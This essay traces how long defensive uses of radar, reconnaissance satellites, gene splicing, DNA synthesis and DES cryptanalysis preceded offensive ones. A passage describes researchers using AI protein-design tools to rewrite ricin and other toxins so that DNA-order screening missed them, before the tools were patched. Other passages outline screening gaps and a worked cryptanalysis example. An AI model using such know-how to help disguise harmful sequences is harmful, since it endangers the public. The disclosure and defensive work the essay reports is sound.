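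Norsk Luftvern's *The Offence Sets the Agenda*, an AI-assisted article on a Norwegian air defence site, offers a reason to question whether radar was a success for defence. It argues that hardly any Western ground-based air defence system has anticipated a threat in a century, and that defenders answer a new weapon five to ten years after attackers show what it can do. On this view Chain Home was a response of this kind, since the bomber threat had been visible for a decade, and only the speed of the British response was unusual.

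The objection is right about air war as a whole. German airships first bombed London in May 1915, almost 20 years before the Daventry test, so the lead measured from the bomber to radar is about −20 years. The article is less convincing in presenting Chain Home as a direct response to the growth of the German air force. Britain's search for a defence had begun before that growth, though the growth certainly hurried construction. Physics Today's *First field test of radar* (2015) points out that Hitler ordered the air force re-formed on 26 February 1935, the day of the test.

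Radar can have a positive lead while air defence has a negative one, because the two leads measure different things. Radar's lead shows that people used it to protect themselves before anyone used it to bomb them, but not that they were safe from bombers in the meantime. The threat from bombers probably also explains why radar was first used for defence. The ministry that paid for the research had just seen most of the bombers in its own exercises reach London unopposed, and it most wanted warning of the next raid.

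## Satellite imagery, 1960–2026

Radar could warn a country about bombers already on their way. By the late 1950s American officials also wanted to know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and where it kept them. Some politicians said the Soviets were about to take a commanding lead, an idea that became known as the "missile gap". U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but Soviet radar tracked them and every flight risked a diplomatic protest. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, and the flights over their territory ended.

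### Corona and Vela

The replacement was Corona, a series of satellites that photographed the ground and sent the film back to Earth. Kenneth Greer described it in a secret 1973 history, which the CIA (1995) published with other records. Each satellite ejected its film in a capsule over the Pacific, and an aircraft hooked the capsule's parachute in mid-air. If the aircraft missed, the capsule floated until a salt plug dissolved, then sank so that nobody else could collect it.

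The first satellite film came down near Hawaii on 19 August 1960. It covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, but showed nothing smaller than about 40 feet (12 metres) across. Many of the next missions failed, but by August 1961 four successful ones had covered nearly half the area that interested the analysts.

This evidence ended the belief in a missile gap. New information had caused a "sharp downward revision", according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the declassified text of an estimate dated 21 September. US intelligence agencies now thought the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50. The released text does not name the source of the new information, but the CIA reprinted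 the estimate among its reports on Corona's film. Greer thought that without such pictures the United States might have spent far more on weapons, or even blundered into a world war.

The same pictures also helped the United States plan nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. On the first film, interpreters identified 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites. Three days after the capsule came down, officials agreed that the interpreters would report their findings daily to Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers. Its planners used Corona's pictures of Soviet air defences to choose their crews' routes in and out.

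Knowing that the Soviets had few missiles also made a first strike look more feasible. On 5 September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, proposed planning a limited surprise attack on those missiles in case the Berlin crisis turned into war. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, writes that Kaysen wanted an alternative to the existing plan to use thousands of nuclear weapons. Two weeks later General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, advised President Kennedy to strike first if atomic war was inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet targets. Burr does not say that either man relied on Corona, but both proposals required finding the missiles. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that the war plan of August 1962 aimed for a 90 per cent chance of severely damaging known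 missile sites. Two of the plan's five options assumed that the United States would attack first.

Countries can use a list of missile silos to choose targets, but they also need one to limit silos by treaty. Corona satellites found 169 of the 215 new Soviet silos that American missions identified in the year to March 1970, according to the *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book* (1970). Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said President Nixon could sign only because he trusted American intelligence to detect cheating. Helms expected satellites to supply much, but not all, of the evidence.

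If war planning counts as harm, Corona's defensive lead is about −13 months, because the first reports for Strategic Air Command came in August 1960 and the corrected estimate came in September 1961. Zero is probably fairer, because the government had ordered the pictures for both purposes. Under the definition used so far, however, planning a strike is only preparation, as the Soviet experiments with botulinum were. Nobody has fired a nuclear weapon at a site that Corona found, so the lead for nuclear attack, counted from September 1961 to December 2026, is censored at more than 65 years. For conventional bombing, the lead may have ended much sooner. Corona photographed North Vietnam in June 1967, while American aircraft were bombing it, and eventually became almost the only source of data for US military maps.

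The Vela satellites were far less useful for attack than Corona, whose pictures gave locations that treaty monitors and bomber crews both need. The United States launched the first two Vela satellites on 17 October 1963, a week after a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. They carried no cameras, only instruments that detected X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from nuclear explosions, so they could reveal a banned test but not the location of a missile. A government at war could use later detectors of this kind to check whether its own warheads had gone off, which would give an attacker some help. But because there is no known case of anyone using Vela's data to harm people, its lead is censored at just over 63 years, counted from October 1963 to December 2026.

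### Images for everyone

The Soviet Union first recovered reconnaissance film from orbit in 1962, less than two years after the United States. People outside governments waited much longer for comparable images. Landsat, a civil American satellite launched in 1972, produced images in which each pixel covered about 80 metres of ground. The French satellite SPOT 1 matched the resolution of Corona's first camera in 1986, a diffusion lag of 26 years. Corona's last cameras, which flew from 1967, could show objects five feet (1.5 metres) across. No private company sold images as sharp until Ikonos began taking one-metre images in 1999, 32 years later. In June 2005 Google Earth made detailed images of much of the world available free on home computers.

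Civil users quickly found protective uses for these images. Scientists mapped the Mississippi floods of 1973 with Landsat, for example, and rescuers used Google Earth after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Landsat's images were too coarse to help anyone attack a particular building, but Google Earth's were detailed enough. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, then India's president, warned in a 2005 lecture that terrorists could misuse them.

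In January 2007 the British press reported that troops raiding insurgents' homes in Basra had found Google Earth printouts showing British bases. That October a commander of the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a Palestinian armed group, told a British newspaper that his men used Google Earth to help choose targets for rockets fired from Gaza.

The best-known case is the attack on Mumbai that began on 26 November 2008, when ten gunmen who had come by sea from Karachi killed more than 160 people. Investigators cited by Computerworld said the men had learned their way around with Google Earth. The investigators relied partly on the interrogation of the one attacker police captured. Gadgil's *Terrorists used Google Earth* cites unnamed officials who said all ten had studied the city this way.

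Later accounts gave Google Earth a larger role in the Mumbai attacks than the evidence supports. Oneindia's *Google Earth had a part to play in the Mumbai terror attacks* (2012) quotes the American general George Flynn as saying that the attackers did all their planning on Google Earth and had not invested in surveillance. Flynn was citing a magazine article. The group behind the attack had sent a scout, David Headley, who later admitted in an American court that he had made five long trips to India and filmed possible targets. Schneier's *Mumbai Terrorists Used Google Earth, Boats, Food* (2008) makes the related point in its title that the attackers used many ordinary things. John Hanke, who ran Google Earth, also argued that nobody could say an attack would not have happened without it, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Google Earth and the Mumbai Terror Attacks*.

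Among users outside governments, defensive use led offensive use by a little over three years, measured from Katrina to Mumbai, or by about 16 months if the printouts from Basra count as offensive use. Starting from the floods of 1973 would make the lead more than 30 years, but attackers could not have used Landsat's images for the same attacks. There is fairly good evidence that armed groups used satellite images, but much weaker evidence that the images made any attack possible or more deadly.

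### Delay by rule

Governments have tried to keep sharp images away from attackers by controlling the companies that sell them. Since the 1990s an American company has needed a licence to operate an imaging satellite, and a 1994 policy lets the government order it to stop collecting or selling images in a crisis, a power known as shutter control. When regulators first licensed half-metre images, around the end of 2000, they required the company to wait 24 hours before releasing each one.

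Delaying the release of satellite images by a day helps protect things that move, such as a convoy, which will be somewhere else by the time a buyer sees the picture. The delay doesn't protect hotels or airfields, which stay in place, so the gunmen in Mumbai could have used pictures that were months old.

For fixed places, the United States tried limiting image detail instead. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from companies abroad, and regulators set the limit at two metres. Foreign companies were selling much sharper images by the early 2010s, so for much of that decade the rule mainly determined which companies could sell them. Regulators kept the two-metre limit until 2020, when they lowered it to 40 centimetres.

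In October 2001, as the bombing of Afghanistan began, the US government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's images of the country for about $1.9 million a month. It let the deal lapse after two months. While the deal lasted, nobody else could buy one-metre pictures of the war, because Ikonos was the only civilian satellite taking them. The Taliban probably would have had little use for the pictures, and critics suspected that the real aim was to keep journalists from seeing the damage.

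In March 2008, the Pentagon banned Google's teams from taking street-level pictures of American bases, according to CBS News' *Mumbai Attackers More Tech Savvy Than Cops*. This was easier than restricting satellite imagery, because Google's teams needed permission to enter a base, while a satellite company can photograph one without permission.

### Ukraine and Iran

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American companies published images of Russian military columns and supplied more to the Ukrainian government. Keeping images from Russia was harder. In January 2023 the United States sanctioned Spacety, a Chinese satellite company, for allegedly providing radar images of Ukraine to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. Ukrainian officials also suspected that Russia was buying American images through intermediaries before and after its missile strikes. The clearest interruption of supply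 hurt Ukraine, the side under attack. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing, to press the country towards peace talks, and restored access within days.

The restrictions went much further after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, which operates a large fleet of imaging satellites, began delaying the release of its images of the region by 96 hours. On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks, and Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported that its main American competitor, Vantor, was also delaying or blocking images. On 4 April, Planet began withholding its images of the region indefinitely at the US government's request, according to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. The American Bazaar's *Key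 Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026) reported that the ban covered images taken from 9 March onward and that Planet expected it to last until the war ended.

Planet told its customers in an email, which the Columbia Journalism Review published, that the government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily". The government therefore did not have to use shutter control. Planet had said the earlier delay was meant to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians.

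It is hard to establish whether these restrictions protected anyone. Iran attacked American bases in the Gulf during the war, but the bases had been in the same places for years, and Iran could have located them from older pictures, which were plentiful. New pictures would have been more useful for finding aircraft that had moved and for checking whether missiles had hit. Planet released images of Dubai's Jebel Ali port from before and after an Iranian attack, which showed the public the damage but could also have helped Iranian officers judge their aim. A long delay in releasing images prevents that use, but Chinese companies and the Russian government have their own satellites and are not bound by American requests. If Iran had access to their pictures, the American restrictions achieved little.

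The drawback of withholding satellite images is easier to see. Journalists use them to check what armies say about strikes, so withholding them removes a protective use along with the harmful one. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East as Iran war*, which relays a report in *The Economist*, describes a researcher who found on 6 March that pictures of the Iranian coast he had viewed a day earlier were no longer available. *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, begins with one such strike, the missile that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

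### Finding what used to hide

Corona satellites could photograph missile silos as often as the weather allowed, because silos don't move. Nuclear powers responded by burying missiles under thicker concrete and by putting others on submarines and trucks. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's 2017 paper *The New Era of Counterforce* argues that neither method works as well as it did, because more accurate weapons have made concrete less protective and better remote sensing has made missiles harder to hide. If that is right, remote sensing is weakening a protection that many governments rely on, the expectation that an attacked country can always strike back. A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may build more of them or prepare to fire them sooner.

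The forum post *AI and ISR* adds that a truck carrying a missile used to be safe largely because satellites and other sensors collected far more data than analysts could examine in time. Machine learning is good at this kind of search.

Other scholars disagreed. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018), in *Correspondence*, debated whether the change was a new era or a "new error", with Lieber and Press defending their case. One reason for doubt is that an attacker must find every weapon at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all 20 is

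$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives to retaliate. The country can improve those odds with decoys, tunnels and jamming, which are often cheaper than satellites. On the other hand, the launchers' chances may not be independent, since a sensor that sees through one camouflage net will probably see through the rest.

The same calculation supports one of Lieber and Press's warnings, that disarmament becomes riskier as sensing improves. If the country has ten launchers instead of 20, the attacker's chance of finding them all rises from 36 to 60 per cent. Hiding the launchers better would restore the country's safety but make them harder to count. The 1972 agreements depended on each side being able to count the other's missiles from space.

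## Genetic engineering and DNA synthesis, 1973–2026

Satellites were little help in checking compliance with the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, because a factory that grows microbes for medicine looks much like one that grows them for bombs. The Indiana plant that the United States built in 1944 to fill anthrax bombs later produced antibiotics, according to *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2001) by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. In 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature, biologists learned to genetically engineer microbes.

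### An open history and a secret one

In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. This technique, called gene splicing, lets bacteria given the gene for a human protein make that protein in bulk.

Biologists worried about accidents almost at once. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, although a few Soviet scientists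 attended.

The first medicine from gene splicing was human insulin, which American regulators approved in October 1982. Until then people with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Volunteers had received the genetically engineered kind in 1980, but only in a safety trial.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly working on the same technique. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian producer of medicines and eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered germs to resist antibiotics and to produce substances that harm the body.

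| Date | In the open | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Cohen and Boyer splice genes | |
| April 1974 | | Soviet government creates Biopreparat |
| July 1974 | Berg's group calls for a pause | |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting | |
| Early 1980s | Regulators approve human insulin | Soviet Union builds an anthrax bomb plant in Kazakhstan |
| 1989 | | Vladimir Pasechnik defects and tells Britain |
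| 1992 | | A second senior scientist defects and confirms it |

According to former Soviet officials whom Meselson cites, the Soviet government thought President Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in 1969 was a hoax. It also knew how far ahead the United States was in molecular biology. Soviet planners therefore saw American progress in civilian science as a military threat. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had ten fermentors of 20,000 litres each, machines for filling bombs, and underground storage for the bombs. Its former deputy director said the plant made test runs but never built up a stockpile.

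By 1988, gene splicing had been used in medicine for six years and had no known military use. Defectors later revealed preparations for military use but no attack, so strictly speaking the defensive lead did not change. Nobody had documented an attack with a genetically engineered germ by December 2026, so the lead is censored at more than 44 years.

Counting from the start of the Soviet programme gives a very different answer, −8 years (1974 − 1982), because a state was trying to turn the technique into a weapon before it had helped any patients. That comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the start of the weapons work against the end of the insulin work. Boyer co-founded Genentech, which developed the insulin, in 1976, only two years after the Soviet programme began.

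Secrecy also reversed the usual discovery lead. For 15 years, from 1974 to 1989, the people who would have had to develop drugs against the weapons did not know what the weapon makers were working on. Experts could misjudge even visible evidence. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an account Meselson found plausible in the 1980s, before he led the team that disproved it.

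### Does every technology become a weapon?

In August 2000 Meselson told a conference that every major technology had been "intensively exploited, not only for peaceful purposes but also for hostile ones". His examples were metallurgy, explosives, internal combustion, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy. Other writers have since repeated the claim as if it were a law. The National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) states it almost as broadly. A Brookings chapter (2013) quotes two experts who limit it to technologies "with military utility".

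Meselson asked whether biotechnology had to follow the pattern, and he had evidence that it might not. For decades, governments had been able to make devastating germ weapons, yet the only use he knew of was Japan's in Manchuria. He did not mention Germany's use of germs for sabotage in 1915. Chemical weapons had also rarely been used since the First World War, despite hundreds of conflicts.

Whether the claim is true depends largely on how broadly one defines a technology. All six of his examples are large families of inventions, and a large enough family will nearly always include a weapon. Narrower technologies, such as Jenner's cowpox vaccine and the Vela satellites, are exceptions. Limiting the claim to technologies with military utility removes these exceptions but leaves the claim with little content, because armies tend to use what is useful to them.

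"Exploited" is ambiguous too. If developing a weapon is enough, biotechnology has qualified since the 1970s, and Meselson answered his own question when he described the Soviet programme. If the word requires an attack, the question is still open for gene splicing. Even if the claim is true, it gives no dates, so a defender cannot use it to judge whether there is time to prepare. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight, whereas gene splicing has gone 53 years without a documented attack.

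Meselson had also cited an FBI assessment, reaffirmed in 1999, that the bureau knew of no terrorists planning to use such weapons in the United States. His talk was published in September 2001, the same month that someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, though a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to prove it. Nobody had genetically engineered the anthrax, so the attack did not end the lead of defensive uses of gene splicing over offensive ones, but if the FBI was right, the spores came from a defensive programme.

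### Mousepox, polio and the 1918 influenza

Governments had begun to worry about published research as well. In early 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people, to try to make wild mice infertile. The altered virus instead killed the mice, including some that the scientists had vaccinated. Readers asked whether altering smallpox in the same way could have the same effect. In 2004 a National Academies committee recommended reviewing such experiments, and the US government set up an advisory board on dual-use biology.

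Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York had published a more deliberate demonstration in 2002. They made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, with no live virus to start from, and it paralysed or killed mice. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), specialists were not surprised, because researchers had produced the virus from cloned DNA in 1981. But policymakers learned that locking up samples of a virus might no longer keep people from obtaining it. Wimmer called the work a warning about terrorists, but attackers could read it on the same day as defenders, so it gave defenders no discovery lead.

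In October 2005 American scientists reported that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, to learn why it had been so deadly. This time the advisory board reviewed the work before publication and supported publishing it. The government then added the virus to its list of select agents, the germs and toxins that laboratories may keep only with official permission.

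All three studies had a protective or scientific purpose, and nobody is known to have used any of them to hurt people. They therefore count as demonstrations and do not mark the end of the defensive lead.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Laboratories that need a piece of DNA usually buy it. They send a company the sequence, written in DNA's four-letter code, and receive the molecule by post. Screening means that the company checks the order before making the DNA.

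Software compares the ordered DNA sequence with databases of known genes. It also works out which protein the DNA would encode, since many different sequences can encode the same protein. The software usually flags an order if the closest known match for any stretch of it comes from a regulated germ or toxin. An expert then examines the flagged order, because harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. It can fill the order, refuse it, or report it to the authorities.

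Blue Heron Biotech, an American DNA maker, was among the first companies to screen orders, and it tested early screening software after the anthrax letters. Many other companies did not screen. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, 78 letters out of about 185,000, delivered to a house in London. Industry groups finished two similar screening codes in November 2009, about seven years after the polio paper. The US government followed in October 2010 with the first guidance from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Both the codes and the guidance were voluntary.

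Cost explains part of the delay. Epstein and colleagues write that the price of synthetic DNA fell while the experts who examined flagged orders remained expensive, so screening took a growing share of companies' revenue. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list. They dropped it within months, after critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used.

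Voluntary screening was also uneven. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill disguised orders for DNA from which a skilled laboratory could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. The companies' trade association called the test misleading because its members knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This objection is a reasonable defence of the companies' customer checks, though it is less convincing as a defence of their screening software.

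### Toxins rewritten by AI

Screening by similarity works only if a dangerous protein resembles one already in the database. AI programs for designing proteins make that resemblance less certain, because people can use them to rewrite much of a protein's sequence while trying to keep its shape and function. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann compared this to paraphrasing a text to get past a plagiarism checker.

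They first tried it in October 2023, before a workshop on AI safety. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they used AI to rewrite the toxin ricin and submitted the sequences to four DNA companies for screening. Nearly all the sequences passed. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper.

They told those who could repair the weakness before telling the public, as software makers do with a newly found flaw. Staff from DNA companies and makers of screening software worked on the larger study that followed, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The team generated more than 75,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to TMCnet's *AI Slips Past DNA Filters, Reveals “Zero-Day” in Biosecurity*,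 and ran them through four screening tools. Thousands went undetected. The software makers then updated their tools, which caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous variants in a second trial, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

The two results are not strictly comparable, because the near-total failure of 2023 concerned variants of one toxin, while the 97 per cent covers only the variants most likely to still work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. The improvement is still large, because some of the tools had been missing many such sequences.

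*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, 23 months after the first technical report. The discovery lead was shorter, at about 13 months, because confidentiality ended in December 2024, when a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, described the problem and the repair. This figure assumes that nobody hostile had the same idea earlier, though someone could have, since the design programs were freely available. After publication, the team kept its most sensitive data and code with a biosecurity organisation that vets requests for access.

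This is one of the few cases in biology where defenders found a weakness, kept it quiet and fixed it before any known attack. It helped that only a few organisations had to act. They updated software they already ran, and customers didn't have to do anything. The fix did not help companies that did no screening.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then tested whether the repaired tools could recognise short pieces of rewritten proteins. Two of the four reliably detected pieces as short as 50 letters without further changes, and updates improved the other two. Horvitz nevertheless argues that companies urgently need other methods. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes judging an order by what its protein would do, starting with toxins. This is harder, but a designer who needs a protein to cause harm cannot easily disguise its function.

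### Rules at last

In 2024, American officials tried to make screening compulsory by requiring scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that declared they screened. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within about three months.

The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as considerably stricter. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and report flagged orders to the authorities. New benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, must not run any job the software has not cleared. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five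 years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after Wimmer's warning.

It still covers only purchases with federal research money. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards institute would get the money to carry out its role. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker might still split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may buy back but are not required to.

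Other countries are further behind. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain has only voluntary guidance, and that the European Union expects to adopt compulsory screening in 2027, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. China has no national policy, though its largest DNA makers have joined the industry's scheme. Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to influence foreign suppliers anyway, because American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases.

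AI has added to the pressure for compulsory screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in a letter asking Congress to require it, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. A separate White House policy on dangerous biological research, issued on 28 July, calls for monitoring AI's dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

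It is less clear how much AI has raised the risk. Epstein and colleagues think language models could substantially lower the expertise an attacker needs. Sceptics have long argued that growing and handling a virus takes practical skill that nobody can learn from instructions alone. That difficulty may well be why a quarter-century of weak screening has not led to a known attack, but it would be unreliable protection if AI makes the skill easier to acquire. AI also helps defenders. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, researchers have used protein design to make molecules that bind to the viruses that cause influenza and COVID-19, and these molecules could become treatments or detectors.

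### Eleven months for a vaccine

If screening fails, the next defence is usually a vaccine. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and American regulators first authorised a vaccine against it 335 days later, on 11 December. The American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on the sequence for their own vaccine by 13 January, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing.

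In 2021 CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, proposed cutting the time to 100 days, and the G7 governments backed the idea. For a newly engineered germ, even that would be late. Defenders could not begin until they had its sequence, which they would probably get only after the attack, so their lead would be zero at best:

$$0 - 335 = -335 \text{ days} \qquad\qquad 0 - 100 = -100 \text{ days}$$

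Saving 235 days could prevent an enormous number of infections, but the usable lead would still be negative. The lead would be even worse than these figures indicate, because vaccinating people takes time after a vaccine is authorised. By December 2021, a year after the first authorisation, more than half the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

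A defence against an unknown germ can be ready in time only if it works without anyone having identified the germ. Masks, clean indoor air and spare hospital capacity all work this way, and so can a vaccine that protects against a whole family of viruses. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

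## The secret attack on DES, 1974–1998

The researchers who disguised toxins with AI kept the weakness they found confidential for about 13 months. A powerful attack on codes like DES stayed secret for much longer. The designers of DES at IBM knew of the attack by 1974 and strengthened their code against it without explaining how or why. Nobody published the attack until 1990.

DES began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that a thief who tapped an unprotected line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty.

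The US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, was looking for a code to protect the government's unclassified data. It chose IBM's design, published it for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, DES became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, especially for financial data.

### How DES scrambles a block

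DES is a block cipher, a procedure that encrypts a message one fixed-size block at a time. It takes 64 bits (ones and zeros) of readable *plaintext* and a 56-bit key, and produces 64 bits of unreadable *ciphertext*. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. The procedure is public, so the key is the only secret. An attacker who has one block of plaintext and the matching ciphertext can try keys until one turns the plaintext into the ciphertext. This is called brute force. DES has 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

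DES splits each block into two halves of 32 bits and scrambles them in 16 rounds. A round has four steps:

1. Stretch the right half to 48 bits by using some of its bits twice.
2. Combine the result with 48 bits of the key by XOR, an operation (written ⊕) that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ.
3. Cut the result into eight groups of six bits, and look up each group in a fixed table called an S-box, which gives four bits in return.
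4. Shuffle the 32 bits that come out, XOR them with the left half, and swap the halves.

Every step of DES except the S-boxes is linear, so each output bit of such a step is an XOR of certain input bits. Anyone could break a completely linear cipher with simple algebra, which is why the security of DES depends heavily on what is in the S-boxes.

### Finding a key from differences

Differential cryptanalysis, the attack IBM knew about, uses pairs of plaintexts that differ in bits the attacker has chosen. The attacker does not know the key, but XORing the same key into both texts leaves the difference between them unchanged:

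$$(A \oplus K) \oplus (B \oplus K) = A \oplus B$$

The attacker can therefore know the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input.

For a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than others. There are 32 pairs of six-bit inputs that differ by 110100. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come from two of these pairs. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir show that in the first S-box of DES, the output difference 0010 comes from eight pairs and 0100 from only one, while eight of the 16 differences never occur.

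This unevenness reveals parts of the key. Suppose the attacker knows that DES combined the bits 000001 in one text, and 110101 in the other, with the same six bits of the key, and that the S-box outputs then differed by 1101. Only four pairs of inputs produce that output difference. One of them is 000110 and 110010. If the first text entered the S-box as 000110, the key bits must be

$$000001 \oplus 000110 = 000111$$

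and if it entered as 110010, they must be 110011. The four pairs together leave eight possible keys out of 64. A second pair of texts narrows the choice further.

| Bits before the key | Output difference | Key bits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 000001 and 110101 | 1101 | 000111, 010001, 010111, 011101, 100011, 100101, 101001, 110011 |
| 100001 and 010101 | 0011 | 000000, 010100, 010111, 100000, 100011, 110100 |

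Only 010111 and 100011 appear in both rows. A third pair of texts, with a different input difference, can settle which is right.

Attacking all 16 rounds is much harder, because the attacker sees only the plaintext and the final ciphertext and has to guess how the difference changes in between. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds and holds about once in 234 tries. They could work around a few rounds at the beginning and end, but the pattern still had to hold for 12 rounds, or six repetitions:

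$$234^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{14} \approx 2^{47}$$

Most pairs break the pattern and yield more or less random candidate keys, but the few that follow it all yield the right key, which stands out once there are enough of these pairs. The attack therefore needs about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen plaintexts. The attacker must also get the victim's own machine to encrypt all of them, more than a million gigabytes of text, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

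### Sixteen years of silence

IBM's designers had deliberately made the attack this difficult. They called it the "T attack", and one of their rules for the S-boxes was to minimise the probability of the pattern that Biham and Shamir later found worked best for it. Biham and Shamir also found that reordering the same eight S-boxes could cut the number of plaintexts needed to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 500 times fewer, and that random S-boxes made DES very easy to break.

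IBM let the government publish the whole algorithm, but not the rules used to design it. Coppersmith writes that IBM decided this after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

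The silence made people suspicious. IBM had changed the S-boxes after the NSA reviewed them, and critics wondered whether the agency had planted a weakness that only it could use. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. IBM could not properly answer the critics because the NSA had asked it not to discuss the test results.

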